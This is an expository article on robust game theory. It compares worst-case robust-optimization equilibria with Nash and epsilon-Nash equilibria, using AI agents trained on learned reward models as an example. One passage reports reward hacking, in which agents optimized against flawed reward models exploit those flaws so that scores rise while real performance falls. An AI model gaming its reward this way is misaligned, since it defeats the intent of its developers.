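# Robust equilibria and misspecified rewards: how far worst-case play departs from Nash equilibrium

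## Games, reward models and approximate equilibrium

Robust game theory studies games in which players do not know their exact payoffs. Each player knows only a set of possible payoffs and chooses the strategy with the best worst-case result over that set. A combination of strategies is a robust-optimization equilibrium if no player can improve their worst-case result by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. It is usually compared with the Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome when players know their payoffs. The mathematical question of how far apart the two can be has its roots in economics and operations research. It now has practical importance in artificial intelligence because developers train agents on reward functions fitted to data, those functions contain errors, and many of the agents act alongside other agents.

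### A game between two agents

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. For example, suppose a shop runs two AI agents. A buying agent places either a small or a large order with the supplier. At the same time, without seeing that choice, a warehouse agent either keeps the shelves as they are or clears extra space. In each cell of the table, the buying agent's payoff comes first.

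| | Warehouse keeps shelves | Warehouse clears space |
|---|---|---|
| **Small order** | 6, 6 | 5, 3 |
| **Large order** | 7, 2 | 8, 8 |

A strategy is a player's plan for choosing an action. A pure strategy always picks the same action, while a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and its payoff is the average weighted by those probabilities. If the warehouse agent keeps the shelves and the buying agent tosses a fair coin between the two orders, the buying agent's expected payoff is 6.5. A strategy profile lists one strategy for every player.

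A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against what the others are doing. In the shop, a large order is the buying agent's best reply both to full shelves (a payoff of 7 rather than 6) and to cleared space (8 rather than 5). The warehouse agent's best reply is to keep the shelves full when the order is small and to clear space when it is large. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. The shop's game has exactly one, a large order and cleared space, because the buying agent always does better with a large order and the warehouse agent's best reply to that is to clear space.

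Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whoever is losing would rather have shown the other side, so the only equilibrium has both players choosing heads half the time. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium once players can randomize (use mixed strategies). The proof maps each strategy profile to the set of profiles made up of best replies to it, then uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some profile belongs to its own set. Nash also observed that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same payoffs, but that this need not hold in other games. This matters for any claim that some other profile is "close to Nash",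 because the payoffs of a game's equilibria can differ widely.

The deviation gain measures how far a profile is from being stable. It is the most that one player could add to its own payoff by changing its strategy while everyone else stays put. Write uᵢ for player i's payoff function, sᵢ for its strategy and s₋ᵢ for the strategies of all the others. Then

deviation gain of player i = max over s′ᵢ of uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

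In the profile with a small order and full shelves, the buying agent's deviation gain is 7 − 6 = 1 and the warehouse agent's is 0. An epsilon-Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player's deviation gain exceeds epsilon, so this profile is a 1-Nash equilibrium. At a true Nash equilibrium, every deviation gain is zero.

If both agents toss fair coins, the buying agent averages 6.5 and could get 7.5 by always ordering large, while the warehouse agent averages 4.75 and could get 5.5 by always clearing space. The gains are 1 and 0.75, so this profile is also a 1-Nash equilibrium, although it has little in common with either of the others. Epsilon is measured in units of payoff, so it can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying every number in the table by 100 would raise the deviation gain for the small order and full shelves from 1 to 100.

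### Where the payoffs come from

A textbook game comes with its payoff table, but somebody has to supply the rewards for an agent in training. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error towards higher reward, classically assumes that the reward function is given. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is natural enough in games, where winning and losing define the reward, but that a good answer from a language model is hard to capture in a formula. Developers therefore show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better. They use the answers to fit a reward model, a function that scores any output, and then train the agent to score highly while keeping it close to a reference version of itself.

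To get from comparisons to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give it in its standard form: in context x, an evaluator prefers output y to output y′ with probability

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))),

where r is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of four points about 98%. If the shop's payoffs were scores of this kind, the buying agent's gain of 1 would mean that evaluators, looking at a shop with full shelves, prefer the large order to the small one roughly three times in four. Only differences between scores count. Adding a constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, and every deviation gain as well.

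In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) give each agent a separate evaluator, either a person or an automated script, who judges only that agent's contribution. They fit one reward model per agent, combine the models into a single reward that rises whenever any one of them rises, and train the agents on it with a standard algorithm. On benchmark tasks and a phone production line, these agents did about as well as agents trained on the ground-truth reward. Learned rewards can therefore work, at least when the evaluators are consistent.

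Reward models can also be wrong, most obviously because they were trained on too little data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data", meaning that many different functions fit the comparisons equally well but differ elsewhere. Training the agent makes this worse, because it pushes the agent towards behaviour that the data may never have included. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this shift as the main reason why a reward model with low error on its own data can still produce an agent that does badly. Games add another difficulty, because stability depends on what agents would have gained from actions they did not take. Records of small orders and full shelves, however many, do not show what the buying agent would have gained from a large order.

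Noisy labels are a milder problem. People make mistakes, and they judge outputs of nearly equal quality inconsistently. One experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the label a noiseless evaluator would have given. Reward optimization still followed the same general trend, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper's hypothesis is that such noise averages out with more comparisons.

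More comparisons do not help when the model has the wrong form. Bradley–Terry assumes that all choices depend on a single score per output, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways in which human preferences violate this assumption. Preferences can be cyclic, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when a different quality decides each comparison. Different annotators also want different things, which pairwise comparisons alone cannot disentangle. Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases the fitting procedure finds the closest preferences that scores can represent, giving more weight to pairs that come up more often. Suppose that evaluators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability two thirds, and that all three pairs are equally common. The best fit then gives A, B and C the same score and predicts an even chance for every pair, no matter how many more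 comparisons are collected.

An agent trained hard against a faulty score tends to find the faults, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained language models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used the reward model alone, the score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that more capable agents are also better at discovering subtle flaws in a reward. Partly for this reason, developers of language models have been moving to rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, but counselling and creative writing have no such check.

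### Nominal, worst-case and true payoffs

There are now three payoff functions, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose the shop's records contain thousands of small orders and only a handful of large ones, so the scores for small orders are reliable, but the buying agent's scores for large orders could be off by up to 4 points in either direction. For simplicity, assume the warehouse agent's payoffs are exactly right.

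| Buying agent's payoff | Nominal | Worst-case | True, if the scores for large orders are 4 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small order, full shelves | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Small order, cleared space | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Large order, full shelves | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| Large order, cleared space | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The nominal payoffs are the best guesses, here the reward model's scores, and the game with these payoffs is the nominal game. The uncertainty set contains every payoff function that the player regards as possible, including the nominal one. For the buying agent, it allows any error of up to 4 points on large orders. The worst-case payoff of a profile is the lowest value that any function in the set gives it. This value helps the player choose cautiously but is not a forecast. The buying agent has no particular reason to think that a large order will be worth its worst-case value of 3.

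The true payoffs are the ones the shop's owners actually care about, and the game with these payoffs is the true game. The last column shows just one possibility. The true payoffs may lie inside the uncertainty set, as they do there, or outside it if whoever drew up the set was too confident. The idea of true payoffs is itself somewhat idealized. Mu and colleagues explicitly assume that a true reward function exists for the task, which is a substantial assumption where evaluators disagree. If two owners rank the outcomes differently, there are two candidates for the true game, and a profile that is stable in one may be unstable in the other.

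The claim "no agent can gain more than epsilon by deviating" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the payoffs used to measure the gain.

### Three questions about a robust equilibrium

The phrase "robust equilibrium" has several meanings. Some game theorists use it, or a similar term, for an equilibrium that survives small mistakes by the players. Others mean a profile that remains an equilibrium, or nearly one, in every game with similar payoffs, a much more demanding requirement than worst-case planning. In another line of work, the players know their payoffs only through probability distributions and guard against the worst distribution. In machine learning, "robust" often refers to the data. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), for example, is about finding equilibria when some of the preference data have been corrupted. From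 here on, "robust equilibrium" means a robust-optimization equilibrium, a profile in which each player's strategy maximises that player's worst-case payoff given the strategies of the others.

In the shop example, the robust equilibrium is a small order and full shelves. The buying agent orders small because its worst-case payoff is higher than with a large order, whether the shelves are full (6 against 3) or space has been cleared (5 against 4). The warehouse agent's best response is to keep the shelves full.

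1. Is the robust equilibrium nearly stable in the nominal game?
2. Is it close to a Nash equilibrium of the nominal game?
3. Is it nearly stable in the true game?

At the robust equilibrium in the shop example, the buying agent could gain 1 in nominal payoff by switching to a large order, and the warehouse agent could gain nothing by switching. The robust equilibrium is therefore a 1-Nash equilibrium of the nominal game. Whether that counts as nearly stable depends on the scale of the payoffs, but a gain of 1 is at least modest beside payoffs of 6 to 8.

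The agents' play is far from Nash equilibrium. In the nominal game's only equilibrium, the order is large and the space is cleared. Here both agents do the opposite, and each gets 6 when it could have had 8. So even when each player would gain little by deviating alone, their behaviour can be far from equilibrium, and each can lose more than epsilon.

Stability in the true game depends on the direction of the reward model's error. If its scores for large orders are 4 points too low, as in the last column of the table, the buying agent could truly gain 11 − 6 = 5 by switching away from the cautious profile, five times the nominal gain. If they are 4 points too high, a large order at full shelves is truly worth 3, neither agent can gain by switching, and the cautious profile is an exact Nash equilibrium of the true game. The nominal equilibrium is then not an equilibrium of the true game, because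 with space cleared the buying agent gets 4 from a large order and could get 5 from a small one.

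## How players plan for the worst payoffs

The buying agent in the shop chooses a small order by a rule that Aghassi and Bertsimas (2006) turned into a general model in *Robust Game Theory*. They took the rule from robust optimization, a branch of operations research for planning without reliable probabilities. The planner sets a range of possible values for each unknown quantity and picks the plan whose worst possible result is best. In a game the other players are planning too, so the model has to specify what each player assumes about the others.

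### The model

Write Uᵢ for player i's uncertainty set. All the players know all the sets, and nobody attaches probabilities to what is in them. Everyone also knows that everyone else plans for the worst. The players then choose their strategies once, at the same time. The worst-case payoff of strategy sᵢ against the others' strategies s₋ᵢ is

ρᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) = min over u in Uᵢ of u(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where u(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) is an expected payoff if anyone randomizes. A worst-case best reply is a strategy that makes ρᵢ as high as possible. At a robust-optimization equilibrium every player is playing one:

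ρᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ ρᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative s′ᵢ.

This is Nash's condition with ρᵢ in place of uᵢ. In *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2023) define the robust-optimization equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game with the worst-case payoffs. If each set contains a single function, the robust-optimization and Nash equilibria coincide.

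Players assume the worst about payoffs, but not about each other's actions. The warehouse agent knows the buying agent's uncertainty set and decision rule, so it can work out that a small order is coming, and it keeps the shelves full for a payoff of 6. If it also feared the worst about the order, it would keep the shelves full with probability 5/9 and clear space otherwise. That mix guarantees about 4.67 whatever the buying agent does, but it ignores what the warehouse agent knows about the buying agent. The model treats the two unknowns differently because other players' behaviour can be predicted from their aims, while nothing comparable predicts the error in a payoff.

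Other researchers have made this modelling choice differently. In *ロバスト Nash均衡問題の半正定値相補性問題への変換*, a paper on computing robust equilibria, Nishimura, Hayashi and Fukushima allow uncertainty about the opponents' strategies too.

This attitude is extreme even when it applies only to payoffs. Crespi and colleagues concede that it "may appear paranoid", since the player acts as if nature chose the payoffs to hurt them. They also relate it to the maxmin expected utility of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), a standard theory of decisions without known probabilities. In that theory, a person considers a set of probability distributions and maximizes the lowest expected payoff among them. If the set contains every distribution over Uᵢ, this is the same as the robust player's rule, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on the worst case and no average can be lower than that.

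### Hedging by randomizing

Suppose a player has two actions. One pays 1 + t and the other pays 1 − t, where t is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Either action alone guarantees only 0, since t could be −1 for the first and 1 for the second. Now let the player choose the first action with probability p. The expected payoff is

p(1 + t) + (1 − p)(1 − t) = 1 + (2p − 1)t,

and its lowest value over all t is 1 − |2p − 1|. At p = ½ the unknown t drops out and the player is guaranteed an expected payoff of 1.

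The guarantee depends on whether the player averages over its coin toss before or after looking for the worst t. The robust player averages first, which gives the worst-case expected payoff. Finding the worst t for each action separately and then averaging gives the expected worst-case payoff, which is 0 here because each action's worst payoff is 0. The worst-case expected payoff is never lower than the expected worst-case payoff, because the same t has to apply to both actions. Here it is higher, because no single t gives 0 for both. Aghassi and Bertsimas use the worst-case expected payoff, which is the right one when the payoff function is fixed, though unknown, before the coin lands. If t could depend on which action came up, the coin would give no protection.

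In an ordinary game, a mixed strategy is never worth more than the best action in it, so a player who randomizes at equilibrium is indifferent among the actions used. A robust player can strictly prefer the mix to every action in it, because mixing can hedge against errors in the payoffs. Checking whether such a player could do better therefore requires testing mixed alternatives as well as pure ones. Replacing each cell of a payoff table with its worst case and solving the result as an ordinary game can also give the wrong answer. This method worked for the shop because the errors on the two kinds of large order could both reach −4 at once, so one payoff function was the worst for every strategy.

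### When an equilibrium exists

Aghassi and Bertsimas proved that a game with finitely many players and actions always has a robust-optimization equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies, as long as the uncertainty sets are bounded. Without a bound, the worst case of every strategy could be infinitely bad, so players couldn't compare their strategies by worst case.

The proof that an equilibrium exists can follow Nash's closely. When the other players' strategies are fixed, a player's expected payoff under any one payoff function is linear in the probabilities it assigns to its actions. The worst-case payoff is the lowest of many such linear functions, so it is continuous and concave (a mixture of two strategies guarantees at least the weighted average of their guaranteed payoffs). A best reply therefore exists, and any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. Kakutani's fixed-point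 theorem requires these properties.

Many games in economics have a continuum of actions, such as prices or quantities. Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2017), in *Robust games*, extended the existence result to a wide class of them with concave payoffs, and their 2023 paper loosens the conditions. It requires that:

- each player's action set and uncertainty set is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex;
- payoffs vary continuously with the actions and with the unknown parameters;
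- for every possible value of the parameters, each player's payoff is quasi-concave in its own action, meaning that an action between two others never pays less than the worse of them.

If a player's payoff is quasi-concave in their own action for every value of the parameters, so is their worst-case payoff. Let α* be the worst parameters for an action z between x and y. Under α*, the payoff from z is at least the smaller of the payoffs from x and y, and each of those is at least that action's worst-case payoff. The worst-case payoff from z is therefore at least the smaller of the worst-case payoffs from x and y.

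The conditions that guarantee a robust equilibrium are stricter than the usual ones for a Nash equilibrium, which concern a single known payoff function. The payoffs must be well behaved at every parameter value that a player regards as possible. If they are well behaved only at the nominal values, the nominal game has an equilibrium, but the robust game may not have one.

### Bayesian and ex post equilibrium

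The standard treatment of unknown payoffs is the Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967 and 1968. Its players assign probabilities to the possible payoffs and maximize their expected payoff. The model also covers private information, where a player knows something about its own payoffs that the others do not. Aghassi and Bertsimas also have a version with private information, but in their simpler version no player knows more than the others.

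In that simpler case, a Bayesian player replaces each unknown payoff with its average. If the buying agent thinks errors on large orders average out to zero, it values those orders at 7 and 8 and always orders large, no matter how large the errors might be. To prefer a small order whatever the warehouse does, it would have to believe that the scores for large orders are too high by more than 3 points on average. The robust buying agent orders small because the scores could be too high by 4, however unlikely that is. Unlike the Bayesian approach, the robust approach doesn't depend on a probability distribution that may be wrong, but it also ignores probabilities when good ones are available.

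Ex post equilibrium also uses no probabilities, but it is much more demanding. A strategy profile is an ex post equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium under every payoff function in the uncertainty sets. If players find one, it is an exact Nash equilibrium of the true game whenever the true payoffs lie in the sets, so learning those payoffs would give no player a reason to regret their choice.

Every ex post equilibrium is a robust-optimization equilibrium. Suppose sᵢ is a best reply under every u in Uᵢ, and let s′ᵢ be any alternative. Then for each u,

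u(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ u(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ ρᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Since this holds for every u, it holds for the one that is worst for sᵢ, and so ρᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ ρᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

The reverse is false. In the shop example, the robust equilibrium is no longer stable if the scores for large orders are 4 too low. The shop has no ex post equilibrium because, whatever the warehouse agent does, the small order is better under some payoff functions in the set and the large order is better under others. Robust-optimization equilibria exist far more often, but they are not guaranteed to be stable under every possible payoff.

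### The shape of the uncertainty set

It is tempting to think that players become more cautious as their uncertainty grows. Suppose, however, that every entry in a player's payoff table may independently fall by up to the same amount r. The expected payoff of any profile is a weighted average of the entries, with weights that add up to 1. In the worst case every entry falls by r, so the average falls by r:

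worst-case payoff = nominal payoff − r.

Subtracting a constant from a player's payoffs doesn't change what the player gains by deviating, so the robust-optimization equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the nominal game, whether r is 0.1 or 1,000.

In the shop example, only the scores for large orders are currently unreliable. If the scores for small orders could also be off by up to 4 points, the worst-case payoffs would be as follows.

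| Buying agent's worst-case payoff | Only large orders uncertain | All orders uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Small order, full shelves | 6 | 2 |
| Small order, cleared space | 5 | 1 |
| Large order, full shelves | 3 | 3 |
| Large order, cleared space | 4 | 4 |

When every score is uncertain, the buying agent once again always prefers a large order, the warehouse agent clears space, and the robust equilibrium is the same as the nominal one. The extra uncertainty removes the buying agent's caution, which arose because the scores for large orders were less reliable than those for small ones.

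A robust player's behavior also depends on how the errors in different payoffs are linked, not just on the range of each payoff. In the hedging example, each action pays between 0 and 2, and one gains what the other loses, so an even mix guarantees 1. If the payoffs varied independently over the same ranges, both could be 0 at once. Every mix would then guarantee only 0, and the player would have no reason to randomize.

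Some differences in the set's shape have no effect, because only its worst-case edge matters. Crespi and colleagues illustrate this with two competing firms that are unsure how fast a firm's price falls as its own output rises and how readily customers would substitute one product for the other. A line segment, an octagon and a rectangle that share the same worst-case edge describe different economic relationships between these unknowns but lead to the same behaviour. If that edge is wrong, the predicted equilibrium can be badly wrong too, and Crespi and colleagues warn that their results assume a correctly specified shape.

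### Scaling the set

To study the amount of uncertainty separately from its shape, *Robust games* introduced a scaling parameter, the level of uncertainty δ. Let α⁰ be the nominal value of the unknown parameters (in the shop, the reward model's scores) and let U be the full uncertainty set. At level δ the set is

W(δ) = δU + (1 − δ)α⁰.

Each point of U moves towards α⁰ until it is at a fraction δ of its original distance. The set keeps its shape as it shrinks from full size at δ = 1 to the nominal value alone at δ = 0. If U is convex, the smaller sets lie inside the larger ones, so a worst-case payoff can only fall or stay the same as δ rises. The scaling also ties each robust game to exactly one nominal game, which serves as the point of comparison for the bound on epsilon. A nominal game does not determine a unique robust game, because infinitely many uncertainty sets can surround it.

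At δ = ½, the possible error on the shop's large orders shrinks from 4 points to 2, so a large order is worth at least 5 with full shelves and at least 6 with cleared space. The buying agent now prefers a small order if the shelves are full (6 against 5) and a large one if space is clear (6 against 5). Both the cautious profile and the nominal equilibrium are now robust-optimization equilibria. In a third equilibrium, which uses mixed strategies, the buying agent places a small order two thirds of the time and the warehouse agent keeps the shelves full half the time.

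Crespi and colleagues interpret δ both as the inverse of a player's confidence in the nominal values and as a measure of the player's aversion to uncertainty. A lower δ might therefore mean that the developers have collected better data, or only that they have decided to worry less about the data they have. The equilibrium is the same in both cases.

### Computing the equilibria

The calculation is simplest when the uncertainty set is polyhedral, meaning that it has flat sides and finitely many corners, like a cube. With the strategies fixed, a player's expected payoff is linear in the entries of its payoff table, so the worst case is always at a corner. The player can find its best reply by maximizing a number z that must not exceed the expected payoff at any corner. In the hedging example the corners are t = 1 and t = −1, and the problem is to choose p to maximize z subject to

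z ≤ 2p and z ≤ 2(1 − p).

The solution is p = ½ and z = 1. The player's problem is a linear program, which computers can solve routinely. Finding an equilibrium means solving all the players' programs together, because each program depends on the other players' solutions. Aghassi and Bertsimas showed that for bounded polyhedral sets, the joint problem becomes a system of equations and inequalities like the one for Nash equilibria. Similar methods solve both systems, and both are computationally difficult.

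In *Finding Robust Nash Equilibria*, Perchet (2020) converts the robust game into an ordinary game that existing software can handle, provided the uncertainty has a suitable linear structure. For other cases, Perchet adapts the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a classic method for two-player games, to find robust equilibria directly, as long as the game has no degenerate ties. In *Generalized uncertain Nash games*, Fochesato, Fabiani and Lygeros (2023) use polyhedral sets to model uncertainty about the limits on resources that players share. The robust problem again becomes a larger game without uncertainty. Round uncertainty sets lead to harder mathematics. For spherical sets, Nishimura and colleagues obtain a semidefinite complementarity problem, in which the unknowns include whole matrices.

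Crespi and colleagues provide a procedure for working out worst-case best replies over polyhedral sets and test it on a small symmetric game. Each of two players picks a number between 0 and 1.8. A player who picks x when the other picks y receives

(1 + α(1 − x) − y)x.

The nominal value of α is 0.6, and at full uncertainty it can be anything from 0.1 to 0.8. When x is below 1, a lower α reduces the player's payoff, so the worst case is 0.1. When x is above 1, a higher α reduces it, so the worst case is 0.8. When x is exactly 1, α has no effect. Maximizing the worst-case payoff gives these replies.

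| Other player's choice y | Worst-case best reply x |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | (1.8 − y)/1.6, which falls from 1.125 to 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 5.5 − 5y, which falls from 1 to 0 |
| 1.1 to 1.8 | 0 |

Over a wide middle range, the player picks exactly 1, the only positive choice for which α has no effect. The player is again hedging, but this time without randomizing.

The nominal game has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose about 0.73. The robust game has seven. In one, both players choose about 0.92. The other six form three mirror-image pairs, in which the players choose 1 and 0.5, 1.125 and 0, or about 1.09 and 0.06. In the last pair, the player who chooses the higher number plans for α = 0.8 and the other plans for α = 0.1, although both have the same payoffs and the same uncertainty set.

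## The bound on epsilon

All seven equilibria in that example are approximate Nash equilibria of the nominal game. This tells us little by itself, because every profile in every game is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium if epsilon is large enough. The important questions are how large epsilon has to be and whether we can tell before finding the equilibrium.

### The opportunity cost of uncertainty

Caution costs a player something if the nominal payoffs turn out to be right. Crespi and colleagues call this loss the opportunity cost of uncertainty. Fix the other players' strategies s₋ᵢ, write u⁰ᵢ for player i's nominal payoff function, and let s⁺ᵢ be the player's worst-case best reply. The opportunity cost is

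Cᵢ(s₋ᵢ) = max over sᵢ of u⁰ᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − u⁰ᵢ(s⁺ᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Both terms are nominal payoffs. The uncertainty set matters only because it determines s⁺ᵢ. At the shop's robust equilibrium, the buying agent passes up a nominal gain of 1, and the warehouse agent passes up none.

The idea is a game-theoretic version of the loss, or regret, that Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 for one-person decisions. Crespi and colleagues also describe it as the most that a firm would pay to remove its uncertainty while its competitor's output stays the same. That description fits only if the new information confirms the nominal payoffs. When the shelves are full, news that the scores for large orders were 4 points too low would be worth 5 to the buying agent, and news that they were 4 points too high would be worth nothing.

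The definition of opportunity cost holds the other players' strategies fixed, so the cost is not the difference between what a player gets at a robust equilibrium and what it would get at a Nash equilibrium, where the others would usually play differently.

A player can have several worst-case best replies with different nominal payoffs, and the formula then gives a different value for each. At an equilibrium, the correct value is the one for the strategy the player is actually playing.

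### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3 of Crespi and colleagues states that a robust-optimization equilibrium s* is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the nominal game, with

ε = the largest of the players' opportunity costs Cᵢ(s*₋ᵢ),

and that no smaller epsilon will do.

The proof is short. At s* every player is playing a worst-case best reply, so s⁺ᵢ is s*ᵢ and the opportunity cost becomes

max over sᵢ of u⁰ᵢ(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) − u⁰ᵢ(s*ᵢ, s*₋ᵢ).

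This is player i's deviation gain in the nominal game. Since ε is the largest of these gains across players, s* is an ε-Nash equilibrium. It is not one for any smaller value, because some player can gain exactly ε by deviating.

The equality is almost a definition. Any profile is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with epsilon equal to the largest gain any player could get by deviating, whether the players chose it out of caution, by mistake or at random. The theorem adds a name for this gain when players forgo it out of caution. A developer cannot use the theorem to predict how stable a robust equilibrium will be, because calculating the opportunity costs requires knowing the equilibrium.

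Crespi and colleagues suggest using the equality in the other direction. Someone who knows the nominal game and observes the players' strategies can calculate the deviation gains and interpret them as costs of uncertainty, without knowing anyone's uncertainty set. A policy maker could then design incentives for players to reduce their uncertainty, and a seller of information could set a price. This only works if caution is the sole reason the players fall short of their nominal best replies, because a badly trained agent can forgo the same gain as a cautious one.

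### Bounding epsilon before finding the equilibrium

A bound that is useful in advance has to come from the uncertainty set. Take one player at a robust equilibrium and keep the others' strategies fixed. Write u⁰(s) for the player's nominal payoff from strategy s, ρ(s) for its worst-case payoff, and

D(s) = u⁰(s) − ρ(s)

for the shortfall, the amount by which the payoff could turn out lower than its nominal value. The nominal payoff function belongs to the uncertainty set, so the worst case can never be better than the nominal case and D(s) is never negative. For any alternative s′ to the equilibrium strategy s*,

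u⁰(s′) − u⁰(s*) = [ρ(s′) − ρ(s*)] + D(s′) − D(s*) ≤ D(s′) − D(s*) ≤ D(s′).

The term in square brackets is at most zero because s* is a worst-case best reply. The last step drops D(s*), which is at least zero. Epsilon is therefore at most the largest shortfall that any player faces on any deviation. A robust player turns down a nominal gain only if the shortfall on the alternative is at least as large as the gain.

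The middle expression, D(s′) − D(s*), is a sharper bound. It is zero when every entry in a payoff table can independently fall by the same amount r, which is why such uncertainty leaves the equilibria unchanged. The simpler bound gives only ε ≤ r in that case. A player departs from its nominal best reply only when that reply has a larger shortfall than the strategy it plays instead.

Developers can also use the bound to see where accuracy matters. A player's largest nominal gain comes from switching to its nominal best reply, so only the shortfall at that reply affects epsilon. Errors in the scores of actions that no agent would have reason to take do not increase it.

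If no entry in a payoff table can be more than r below its nominal value, no expected payoff can be either, so ε ≤ r however the players randomize. In the shop example, r is 4 and the actual ε is 1. The bound of 4 can't be tightened in general. If a large order with full shelves had a nominal value of 9.9, its worst case would be 5.9, so the buying agent would still order small and forgo 3.9.

The argument also works if each player only comes within η of its highest possible worst-case payoff. The term in square brackets is then at most η, and the bound on epsilon rises by η.

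A robust equilibrium is an exact equilibrium of the game with the worst-case payoffs. An exact equilibrium of one game is an approximate equilibrium of any game with similar payoffs, an idea that is older than robust games. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003) proved a result of this kind for games with several stages in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*. They require each player's action to be within epsilon of a best response after every history of play, and show that equilibria of games with nearly the same payoffs meet this requirement. In one-shot games, if the payoffs of two games differ by up to r, an equilibrium of one is in general only a 2r-Nash equilibrium of the other, because the payoff from the equilibrium strategy could be r too high and the payoff from the deviation r too low. Worst-case payoffs can only be too low, so r is enough here.

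Epsilon in all these bounds is measured only under the nominal payoff function. Other researchers have studied stability across many payoff functions. *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) characterizes the equilibria that do not change under any sufficiently small change in payoffs. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) studies profiles that remain epsilon-equilibria for every payoff function within a small distance of a given one. A robust-optimization equilibrium need not have either property.

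### Bounds proportional to the level of uncertainty

In many games, the shortfall epsilon is at most a constant times the level of uncertainty δ. Crespi, Radi and Rocca showed in 2017 that this bound holds if payoffs are concave in the uncertain parameters, meaning that the payoff at a weighted average of two parameter values is at least the same weighted average of the payoffs at those values.

At level δ, every possible parameter value has the form α = δa + (1 − δ)α⁰, where a belongs to the full set and α⁰ is the nominal value. Write u(α; s) for the payoff from s when the parameters are α, and D₁(s) for the shortfall at full uncertainty. By concavity,

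u(α; s) ≥ δu(a; s) + (1 − δ)u⁰(s) ≥ δ[u⁰(s) − D₁(s)] + (1 − δ)u⁰(s) = u⁰(s) − δD₁(s).

This holds for every possible α, including the worst, so the shortfall at level δ is at most δD₁(s). If M is the largest shortfall at full uncertainty,

ε ≤ δM.

If the players have different levels of uncertainty, the bound is the largest of the products δᵢMᵢ. Crespi and colleagues restate the result as Theorem 8 in the 2023 paper, with a shorter proof based on Theorem 3. Their constant is the largest shortfall against the others' equilibrium strategies, so computing it again requires knowing the equilibrium. Taking the largest shortfall over all profiles removes this requirement but gives a weaker bound.

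The condition is less restrictive than it looks, because it concerns how payoffs depend on the uncertain parameters, not on the players' actions. Every game with an uncertain payoff table meets it, since expected payoffs are linear in the table's entries. Crespi and colleagues point out that payoffs are linear in the uncertain parameters in most games in the literature.

In the game with seven robust equilibria, the payoff is (1 + α(1 − x) − y)x, which is linear in α. At full uncertainty, the shortfall is 0.5x(1 − x) for choices below 1 and 0.2x(x − 1) for choices above 1, whatever the other player does. Its maximum is 0.288, at x = 1.8, so epsilon is at most 0.288δ at every equilibrium. But the nominal best replies are all between 0 and about 1.33, and the largest shortfall in that range is 0.125, at x = 0.5. This lowers the bound to 0.125δ, again without computing any equilibrium.

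Without concavity, the linear bound can fail badly. Suppose a player can take a sure payoff of 0 or a gamble that pays

0.9 − min(1, 10|α|),

where α has a nominal value of 0 and can be anywhere from −1 to 1 at full uncertainty. The gamble's shortfall at full uncertainty is 1, so at δ = 0.1 the linear bound would put epsilon at no more than 0.1. However, an α of 0.1 is already enough to reduce the payoff by 1. The player therefore takes the sure 0 and forgoes a nominal 0.9. Nearly all the damage comes from small errors, so shrinking the set to a tenth of its size does not help.

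A more general bound limits how fast payoffs can change. A payoff function is Lipschitz in the parameters, with constant L, if moving the parameters by some distance never changes the payoff by more than L times that distance. Let R be the set's radius, meaning the greatest distance from α⁰ to any point in the full set. At level δ no possible parameter value is further than δR from α⁰, so the shortfall is at most L times that distance, and

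ε ≤ δLR.

In the example, L is 10 and R is 1, so the bound at δ = 0.1 is 1, not far above the actual 0.9. When payoffs are also concave in the parameters, the linear bound is at least as good, because M can't exceed LR.

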